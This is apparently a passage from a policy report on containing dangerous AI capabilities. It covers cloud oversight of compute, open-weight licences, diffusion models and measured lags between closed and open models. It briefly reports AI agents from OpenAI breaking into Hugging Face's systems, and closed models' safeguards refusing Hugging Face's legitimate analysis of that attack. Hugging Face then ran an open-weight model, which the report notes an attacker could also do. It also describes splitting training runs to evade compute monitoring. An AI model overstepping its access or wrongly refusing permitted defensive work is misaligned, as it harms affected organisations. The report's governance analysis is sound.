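Some entries have stronger evidence than others. The clouds' own announcements support the GPT row, and Google Cloud says that it sells Claude. The evidence for Claude on Azure is *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, which reports that all the hyperscale clouds sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as open-weight models. The database doesn't name the open-weight models, so the unconfirmed ones may well be on sale. Kim's *구글 클라우드, 오픈AI 모델도 제공* (2026) reports Google's claim to be the only hyperscale provider with Gemini, Claude and GPT on one platform, and the two "No" entries follow from that claim. PixelMind AI's *AWS Brings GPT-5.5 and Codex to Bedrock as OpenAI Partnership Goes Production* mentions Meta and Mistral models on Bedrock. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from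 the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, names Amazon and Microsoft among the hosts of Chinese models.

Selling Astra through more clouds does not add another developer. OpenAI still decides which clouds receive a new model, and an order that stopped OpenAI from supplying it would normally keep all of them from offering it. Microsoft may be an exception because its licence to OpenAI's models lasts until 2032, and the 2025 terms left it with rights to their weights and the code that runs them. An order that bound only OpenAI might not stop Microsoft from running a model it already had, so a government might need to control both companies.

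The spread of models across clouds weakens any one provider's power to block a model. If one provider refused to run Astra today, OpenAI could send customers to another. Running a model on more clouds also creates more places from which a thief might steal the weights. Google's customers can switch between models on the same platform and pay with one bill, so a customer whom OpenAI refuses can try Claude or Gemini with little effort. That defeats containment only if Claude or Gemini has the capability in question and its developer is willing to provide it.

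### What a provider can see and stop

A cloud company's power to refuse depends on which service it is providing. It can rent out bare computers on which customers install whatever they like, host a closed model on terms agreed with the developer, or serve an open-weight model, usually without needing anyone's consent.

| Service | What the provider can see | What the provider can stop | What the model's developer can stop |
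|---|---|---|---|
| Bare computers | Who pays, which chips, for how long, power and network use; normally not code or data | A whole account | Nothing, unless it supplied the model on conditions |
| Hosted closed model | Which model each account uses, and when; the text only as far as the contract and design allow | One model or one customer | Supply of the model, and use outside the agreed terms |
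| Hosted open-weight model | The same | One model or one customer, on its own cloud | Nothing by technical means; a licence may set conditions |

The entries for bare computers come mainly from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and six interviews with commercial ones. Providers keep billing records, and they measure electricity use and traffic between machines to maintain the equipment. Some also record how hard each chip is working. They normally can't inspect a customer's code or data, because they design their systems to prevent it. They can close an account easily, but they can't yet refuse one particular model because they don't know which model a customer is running.

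Billing records can still reveal a good deal about training. They put a ceiling on the size of any training run:

operations performed ≤ number of chips × each chip's top speed × time rented

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the customer can perform at most about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The provider would know from the customer's bill alone that the customer had not trained such a model on those chips.

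A customer who rented enough chips to pass the threshold might have used them for something other than training, such as running a finished model for millions of users. Heim and colleagues expect the two to look different, because large training runs keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little contact with the internet. In experiments they cite, software trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 computing jobs distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. A real provider might do worse, they explain, because researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

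Heim and colleagues leave ready-made models outside their main analysis. A host has more control over these because it installs the model itself and knows which one each customer is calling. Google runs OpenAI's models on dedicated machines, sends every request through an isolated gateway, and links the service to audit logs and identity checks, according to Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026). A host can also enforce the developer's choice of customers, as Google did when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a selected group under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for limiting access to its strongest models.

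A developer can cut off a business that depends on it. OpenAI has told Cursor, which makes a programming tool, that its access will end on 12 November 2026, following SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. The contract determines how much a developer can see of its model's use on someone else's cloud. Cloud providers also compete by promising privacy. Google promises to keep customers' prompts within set boundaries, and Amazon advertises that its operators have no access to the chips running the GPT-5.6 models. Companies with confidential data want such protection, but it makes misuse harder for an employee of either firm to notice, though automatic filters can still work. A customer banned by OpenAI might also open an account with a cloud provider that hosts its models, unless the companies share the names of people they have banned.

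With an open-weight model, the host can filter requests or remove the model from its catalogue, but the developer can't withdraw it from other hosts. A customer refused by every host can still rent bare servers and install the weights, leaving the provider able to see little more than power use and billing. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, turned to an open-weight model in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests for help analysing the attack, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. An attacker blocked by the same safeguards could have done this too.

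### Why competition lowers the price of open-weight models

Having more hosts has not made GPT cheaper. Amazon charges the same for OpenAI's models as OpenAI does. Every host needs OpenAI's consent to sell them, so none can take the weights and undercut OpenAI's prices.

Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model. Since every host can run the same weights, customers have little reason to pay one more than another, except for better speed or reliability. If a host charges well above its running costs, another can undercut it, which pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. A host that didn't train the model has no training costs to recover, so it can charge less than the developer and still make a profit.

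A July 2026 Economist article, republished by Hindustan Times, reported that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest other host charged $0.18 for the same model, about 36 per cent less. These prices may be out of date, since Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised its list prices on 16 August, with output prices rising to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. If other hosts did not raise theirs, the gap is now wider.

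Competition among hosts explains only part of the price difference between open and closed models. According to the same Economist article, an average task in one set of tests cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's strongest model and $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable. The two models differ in ability, and Chinese developers have designed many of their models to use less computing power, often through a "mixture of experts", which uses only the relevant part of the model for each request.

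The number of hosts matters more than price to anyone trying to contain a capability. When Fable was unavailable for three weeks in the summer of 2026, many companies tried open-weight models because they could get them from several providers. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many hosts, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing to switch than most, so these figures may overstate how easily other users would move. Price competition may also discourage hosts from paying for safeguards, since customers who want the cheapest tokens have little interest in paying to have their own use checked.

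### Licences that single out large hosts

A developer that publishes its weights can still attach legal conditions. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under its own licence. According to the investor Tunguz, companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This condition would cover Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Two days earlier, Z.ai had released a smaller version under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the model commercially.

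Such conditions are still unusual among Chinese developers. The Manhattan Institute found that 81 per cent of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion weights used either the MIT licence or the similarly permissive Apache 2.0, compared with 29 per cent of American ones.

Z.ai's condition gives it some influence over where customers can buy GLM-5.3 but does little to contain the model's capabilities. Smaller hosts don't need the review. A licence is unlikely to deter someone who wants to use the model for a crime, and they can run a downloaded copy without telling Z.ai. The condition could make misuse harder to detect if it moves customers from large clouds to smaller ones with weaker checks. The Economist reported that China's government was considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese models, possibly including downloads. Such limits could slow the spread of future models but not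 existing ones.

### The case for control through the cloud

The ownership of chips suggests that the cloud could be a better place for control than the developer, though so far it has mostly looked like a way around such control. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It counts chips by comparing their top speed with that of the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together have just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad.

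OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, OpenAI mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Amazon and Google. A government with authority over a few cloud companies could therefore restrict several developers at once, including new ones it had never heard of, which it couldn't do by controlling a single developer.

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers use this position to protect models against theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, check that customers are doing what they say they are, and cut off those who break the rules. They compare this role to that of banks, which check their customers and report suspicious payments.

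Under this scheme, a provider would list the sets of chips powerful enough to train a frontier model. It would verify the identity of anyone who wanted to rent these chips, ask what they were for, and compare the answer with the observed power use and traffic. If the two did not match, its staff would investigate and, where necessary, inform a regulator. The law could also forbid the provider from supplying enough chips for a very large training run until the developer had notified the government or obtained approval. Most customers would be unaffected because their use is too small to matter. Governments have since worked on laws to identify cloud customers and to restrict remote access to chips.

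A provider that had to report large training runs could reveal a model its developer was keeping secret, as DeepMind kept Gopher for a year. Gopher's provider was Google, which owns DeepMind. Heim and colleagues anticipate such cases and want the rules to cover computing that a company uses itself as well as computing it rents out.

The paper acknowledges that shared ownership makes such reports less trustworthy, because cloud companies that own a developer, or hold a stake in one, have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Microsoft remains a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic. The paper recommends spot checks and a scheme for whistleblowers, and suggests that governments might license the providers themselves. It presents these ideas as a conceptual model rather than a finished policy. Its evidence shows that providers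 could collect most of the necessary information, but not how well they would catch a developer determined to hide.

The 71 per cent includes chips owned by Meta, which has no cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's AI laboratory and Meta's) together probably used less than half. Many chips are therefore doing other work, and their owners could rent some of them to a new developer.

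### Smaller clouds, Chinese clouds and customers who move

If the five big US companies own 71 per cent of AI compute and Chinese companies about 5 per cent, roughly 24 per cent belongs to others, including smaller clouds, some developers and many companies that Epoch AI does not list separately. A scheme that covered only the largest providers would have missed EleutherAI, which trained its model on CoreWeave's chips. Smaller providers keep many of the same records as large ones, so a law could cover them too, but a regulator would have many more companies to inspect.

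A developer could also split its work between providers, so that none of them saw a suspiciously large job. Heim and colleagues compare this to breaking a large bank transfer into small ones. Current methods need the chips for a large run to be close together, so it is hard to spread one run across several clouds at once. But a developer can save a partly trained model and continue on another company's machines. In the earlier example, two providers could each supply 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither would know that the total had passed 10²⁶. To prevent this, providers would have to share records, perhaps using techniques that hide each provider's customer secrets from the others.

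Chinese clouds are a harder problem because US law has little power over them. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, the Chinese clouds' 5 per cent is about a million. A Chinese developer that could assemble a tenth of these in one place and run them at 40 per cent of their top speed would perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Frontier models now probably need more than that, and Epoch AI warns that rated speeds may not reflect real performance for Huawei's chips, now China's main source of AI computing power. Even so, a Chinese developer could train a dangerous model while the US share of the world's chips stayed very high. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme would need other countries to join, since developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules.

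Moving is easiest for someone who only wants to run a model. A frontier developer would have to find tens of thousands of chips elsewhere, and the few providers that could supply them would probably notice. Running a published model takes far less hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leading model on a general index of ability, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. Heim and colleagues deliberately set their thresholds too high to affect small customers, so their scheme would not detect a person renting one server. If regulators lowered the thresholds to include that person, providers would have to examine a huge number of ordinary customers, and anyone avoiding the checks could buy a server instead.

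## Formal and statistical models of how capabilities spread

If the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability keeps falling, checks on the largest cloud customers will miss more of the relevant training runs each year. How soon other organisations reach the capability depends on how fast the requirement falls, how much they can spend, and how many of them are trying. Researchers have studied the falling requirement with a formal model and with statistics on hundreds of released models. Basic probability theory shows how the number of organisations trying affects how soon one succeeds.

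### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from what a developer gets for its money. Suppose it spends *i* dollars on a training run. The price of chips determines how many operations, *b*, the money buys, and the developer's algorithms determine the performance, *p*, that those operations produce:

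*b* = *H*(*i*)

*p* = *A*(*b*) = *A*(*H*(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, because chips do more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The improvement makes any given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. It also increases the performance that a given budget buys, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone, so they can move ahead while others reach their previous level.

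The paper illustrates this with a "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes some threshold. A large investor, a company with a moderate budget and a private individual all train models. At first none of them can reach X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor's newest model performs far above the threshold.

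So a leader can stay ahead indefinitely while X reaches everyone. This matters for containment because people often treat a company's technical lead as a sign that it controls what its rivals can do. The lead helps to contain X only while the rivals are still below the threshold. If X first costs *C* dollars to train, and the cost falls by a factor *g* each year, a developer with a constant budget of *B* dollars can afford it after

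*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln *g* years.

The formula does not include the leader's later spending. If the cost of a capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer with a tenth of the original budget can afford it after about two years, however far the leader has advanced by then.

The leader's advantage shrinks when there is little left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer do noticeably better than a poorer one. Diminishing returns to compute have a similar but weaker effect. A small lead can still be valuable when the aim is to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit.

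The basic model assumes that everyone's budget stays constant, that everyone learns of better methods at the same time, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions. Leading developers have raised their spending quickly, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4, and they now publish much less about their methods. Both changes widen their lead. APIs, published weights and theft narrow it, since they let people use a model without paying to train it.

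The paper's curves are conceptual, so we can't use them to estimate whether the individual waits three years or thirty. The order in which people reach X is also less certain for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. A small organisation could conceivably be the first to build a dangerous specialised model, although the authors expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models.

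Pilz and his co-authors also consider whether the leader could use its better models to protect everyone else, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. This might work in computer security, but in biology a better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design. This approach also requires the leader to stay ahead, so it is hard to combine with stopping the leader's training to contain a capability. The leader's performance would stop rising while the access effect continued for everyone else. They expect a pause to work only while few developers can build the dangerous model, and think a long pause would probably need global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

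### What 809 models show about leaders and followers

A rival that steals or rediscovers the leading developers' secret methods could catch up if their lead comes from those methods, but it would also need chips if the lead comes from compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of secret methods and compute in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

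Most of the models came from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, and the researchers added closed ones from other sources. They measured ability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after subtracting what a model would get by guessing. They estimated training compute from each model's weights and tokens, and then fitted this equation:

ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(*c*) + period + developer + remainder

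Here *y* is the score as a fraction and *c* is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100 per cent. Multiplying a model's compute by ten raises its log-odds by 0.79. The period term measures gains that all developers shared over time. The developer term measures how much better one developer does than a group of small developers with the same compute. This is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model.

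An effect of size *d* in any of these terms is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*d* ÷ 0.79). The period term is 0.69 higher for models released from July 2024 onwards than for those released in the first year, and 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) is about 7.5. Reaching the same score therefore took about 7.5 times less compute than in the first year.

| Source of difference | Equivalent factor in compute |
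|---|---|
| Growth in compute between the best early model and the best late one | About 5,000 |
| Methods that spread to all developers | 7.5 |
| A major developer compared with small ones | 2.3 (DeepSeek) to 61 |
| One developer's most and least efficient models (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. Training Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first year, took 10^23.9 FLOP, and training GPT-4.5, the best of the last nine months, took 10^27.6. The score rose by less than the equation predicts from this increase alone, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than predicted for its compute.

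The factor of 5,000 is the least reliable number in the table, because it depends on an outsider's estimate for GPT-4.5. When the researchers repeated the analysis without such estimates, the best late model was DeepSeek V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP, which makes the growth in compute about 80-fold. Compute still contributed about twice as much to the improvement as shared methods did, but a factor of 80 is not much larger than a factor of 61.

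The highest figures belong to Nvidia and Microsoft, neither of which had the best model, so the 61 is not a measure of the value of a leading laboratory's secrets. The study estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but these estimates are so imprecise that the true advantage could be zero. The study shows that some companies are much better than others at making small models perform well.

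That skill matters for diffusion. In early 2023, the smallest training run by a major developer that reached a score of 15 per cent used 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the period, 10^21.4 FLOP was enough, a reduction by a factor of about 50. With small developers included, the factor was nearly 8,000. For the major developers, shared methods and the companies' own methods contributed about equally to the reduction.

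These results support the view that the most advanced capabilities stay concentrated while older ones spread. A developer that is 50 times more efficient still cannot match a rival with thousands of times more compute, so the best models come from whoever can buy the most chips. But the same fiftyfold gain is easily enough for an organisation to reach an older, fixed level of ability that it could never have paid for originally.

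It is less clear how far this applies to dangerous capabilities. A score of 15 per cent is low, and a capability that alarmed a government would probably appear near the frontier, where fewer developers have had time to catch up. A test of academic knowledge may also be a poor measure of skill at breaking into computers. The study excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now lead the field. It also counts only the compute used to train each model itself. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, the small model appears to need little compute because the study leaves out the compute used for the large one.

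The 7.5-fold shared gain depends heavily on small developers. It is not statistically significant among the 122 models from major developers, although it reappears among the larger half of those models. The gain may depend on small developers because they spent part of the period adopting methods that major developers already used.

### Estimates of how fast efficiency improves

To predict when a rival could afford a particular model, we need to know how fast the cost of that model falls. Published estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

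The best-known estimate of how fast algorithms improve comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, or fell almost threefold each year. The paper used results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests. It fitted a formula to these results in which each year's algorithms make a model perform as if it were larger and trained on more data.

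*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year in 2025, and a study of falling prices for running models found about 3-fold. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the cost of running a model can fall without a change in the cost of training one.

Anson Ho was also the lead author of a later estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, *C*. They then assumed

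*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family, which Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But *k* came from only twelve models, all made by one company. Llama 2 alone implies a 4-fold fall each year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20-fold. Including statistical error, the range is from 1 to 50.

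The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, and fits a line for each score through those models over time. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

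Epoch AI has reviewed all these estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess as 10-fold a year, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Stated range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3-fold | Halving every 5 to 14 months | The initial training on text, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Frontier models, leaving out known distilled ones |
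| MIRI, 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | The cheapest models to match an earlier score, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 10-fold | 2 to 50 | A judgement covering all training |

The 3-fold figure and MIRI's figure differ partly because they treat post-training differently. Post-training is the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant or teach it to reason. The 3-fold figure leaves it out. MIRI's figure includes the gains from this stage, but its compute estimates mostly leave out the compute used for it. This overstates efficiency, though probably not by much for most of the models.

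A bigger reason is that fast-following and distillation make catching up easier than leading. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability for 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation lets a developer approach a stronger model's ability with little compute, but doesn't by itself produce a better model. MIRI kept distilled models in its data because real followers would use the method. Ho and his co-authors excluded them from the 2025 estimate because they wanted to measure how capability depends on a model's own training compute.

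MIRI's method also tends to overestimate progress. At each score it picks the model that used the least training compute, so underestimating one model's compute can distort the whole trend line. The trend lines range from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold fall in required compute each year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, made later ones look efficient. When the author removed them, the average dropped from about 60-fold to 44-fold a year, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted the correction but still thought the figures were too high, partly because newer developers train more directly for the tests. Their forecasts for the following year were still similar, with the author predicting a 20-fold fall and the commenter about 13-fold.

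GPT-3's history provides a partial check on these rates. The cost of the final training run fell roughly sevenfold between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, or 2.6-fold a year, mostly because of better chips. That is well below 16-fold, but Meta was not training on GPT-3's answers.

A single yearly rate may be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of recent years. Most innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. The exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grew with scale. It needed 8 times less compute to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues infer that better algorithms have mostly helped developers who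 already had a lot of compute.

If so, the access effect is weaker for small organisations than the headline rates suggest. The cost of matching a fixed model might also fall more slowly as the training run needed to match it gets smaller, since methods that work best at large scale would save less on a small run. The evidence for this is limited, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the conclusions about large models are extrapolated.

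### Matching a $100 million model

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on the final training run of a model with a dangerous capability. If the compute needed to match the model falls by a factor of *g* each year and chip prices stay fixed, matching it two years later costs $100 million ÷ *g*². The table also shows how long a rival with a smaller budget would have to wait.

| Yearly fall in compute | Cost after two years | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $1 million |
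|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $11 million | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | $2.8 million | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16-fold | $0.4 million | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | $0.03 million | 7 months | 13 months |

After two years at the slowest estimated rate, a rival would still need the resources of a well-funded company to pay for the run, whereas at the fastest rate some private individuals could pay for it. This range is too wide for a government to determine whether controlling one developer would keep a capability among large companies for six months or for several years. Cheaper chips would shorten the waits. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of operations per dollar about every two years, which would roughly halve each of the two-year costs.

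The figures leave out the experiments, failed runs and skilled staff that a project like GPT-3 needs, and paying for these would lengthen the waits. Someone with $30,000 and no experience could not build the model even if the bottom row were correct.

Rivals achieved the 16-fold and 60-fold rates in the bottom two rows while they could use the leaders' models and published work, so their costs would probably fall more slowly if a control hid the dangerous model. They could still learn from other developers' models, but only up to the level those models had reached. The 3-fold and 6-fold rates are probably a better guide when a control hides both the leader's model and its methods. The higher rates are more relevant once the leader starts selling its model.

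### How the number of rivals changes the wait

The calculation so far covers one rival at a time, but containment ends when the first rival succeeds. As an illustration, suppose that *k* rivals work independently and that the time each takes to reach the capability follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* months. Under this distribution, a rival that hasn't yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next month.

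The chance that one rival is still without the capability after *t* months is e^(−*t*/*m*). Multiplying these chances together gives the chance that all *k* rivals are still without it, e^(−*kt*/*m*). The time until the first rival gets the capability therefore also follows an exponential distribution, with an average of *m* ÷ *k*. If each rival takes 12 months on average, the first of three gets it after 4 months on average and the first of eight after 1.5. A government that wanted six months of containment would have a 61 per cent chance of getting it with one rival, 22 per cent with three, and 2 per cent with eight.

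This makes the number of developers look decisive, but the result depends on their being independent. Suppose instead that all of them have to wait *s* months for the same thing, such as a paper by the leader or access to its model, before their own work can succeed. The average time to the first arrival is then

*s* + (*m* − *s*) ÷ *k*.

Extra rivals shorten only the second part. The next table uses *m* = 12 months and *s* = 6 months, then shows the effect of a control on the leader that lengthens the shared wait by 6 months.

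| Number of rivals | Independent | Shared wait of 6 months | Shared wait of 12 months under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 8 | 1.5 months | 6.75 months | 12.75 months |

If rivals share a wait, increasing their number from three to eight shortens containment by little more than a month, and the control adds six months of containment regardless of how many rivals there are. The burst of announcements about a year after GPT-3 looks more like the result of a shared wait than of independent arrivals.

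Rivals may share a wait that has nothing to do with the leader. Training a large model takes months, so even eight independent rivals could hardly produce one in six weeks unless some had already started. A minimum training time has the same effect on the formula as waiting for the leader's paper, but controlling the leader would not lengthen training.

In practice, some rivals will depend on the leader's methods or answers and others won't. Suppose eight rivals would each take 12 months on average to reach the capability, and a control completely stops the seven that depend on the leader. The average time until the first rival reaches it rises from 1.5 months to 12, because only one rival is left. If three of the eight can manage without the leader, it rises only to 4 months. The benefit of control therefore depends on how many capable rivals could continue without the leader, which is disputed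 for Chinese developers in particular.

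## Measured delays between the leading models and the rest

Researchers have measured how long other developers take to match the leaders, and these measurements can be used to check assumed waiting times. Most of the measurements compare closed models, whose developers keep the weights, with open-weight models. The comparison matters for containment because nobody can withdraw a capability once thousands of people have downloaded a model that has it. In the years these measurements cover, the leaders sold access to most of their models, so followers may have caught up faster by training on those models' answers.

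### How to measure a lag

Choose an index of ability, and note an open-weight model's score *S* and release date *D*. Then find the earliest date *T* on which any closed model scored at least *S*:

lag = *D* − *T*

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, to measure the lag of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and that 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open-weight model will take to reach 60.

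*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability). Containment depends on the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure until it has closed. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was four to five months behind on the backward-looking measure. Trend lines suggested that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview about eleven months after its release.

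Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from the day the weights became public for each major open-weight release between May 2024 and December 2026. He compared these models only with closed models that the public could use. His scores come from another Artificial Analysis index, which keeps the same scale over time.

| Model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
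| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

These five lags show no steady trend. Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was about three months further behind the leading models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. A US control that stopped every American developer from publishing weights would therefore have left the stronger open-weight model available.

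The lag is shortest when an open-weight model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

The 64-day delay also applies only to the level of Claude Fable 5.1, the highest that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached. It passed the older Claude Fable 5 as well, and people without access to closed models had waited longer for that level. The next table shows the delay to 4 November from several earlier dates on which a closed model of roughly this ability existed.

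| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Days until 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 64 |
| Public release of Fable 5 | 9 June | 148 |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | 7 April | 211 |
| Anthropic's staff have a version of Mythos Preview | 24 February | 253 |

The lower three rows assume that no other open-weight model reached Fable 5's level sooner. The last two also rely on scaling01's estimate, from a different index, that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5. The version that staff had in February may not have been the final one. The delay ranges from two to eight months depending on the starting date. A government that could act as soon as a developer had such a model would have had roughly eight months, compared with five if it waited for Fable 5's public release.

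### The measurements side by side

Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period instead of measuring it at releases. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score, which is uncertain by several points for most models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent day on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. To account for the uncertainty, it redrew the test results at random many times and recalculated all the scores. An open-weight model counted as level with the closed model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the redraws.

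The average lag was four months by this rule, or six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright. Epoch AI had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The index is too coarse to establish that the lag grew by a month.

The rule for choosing which earlier model to count from can change the measured delay by months. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, had an ECI score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, but more than eight counting from GPT-5, the one it had beaten.

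Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the work of METR, a research organisation that measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found longer lags for Chinese models. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It judged the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. As a US agency, CAISI may not be a neutral judge of Chinese competitors, but it committed to its tests in advance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level in cyber with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

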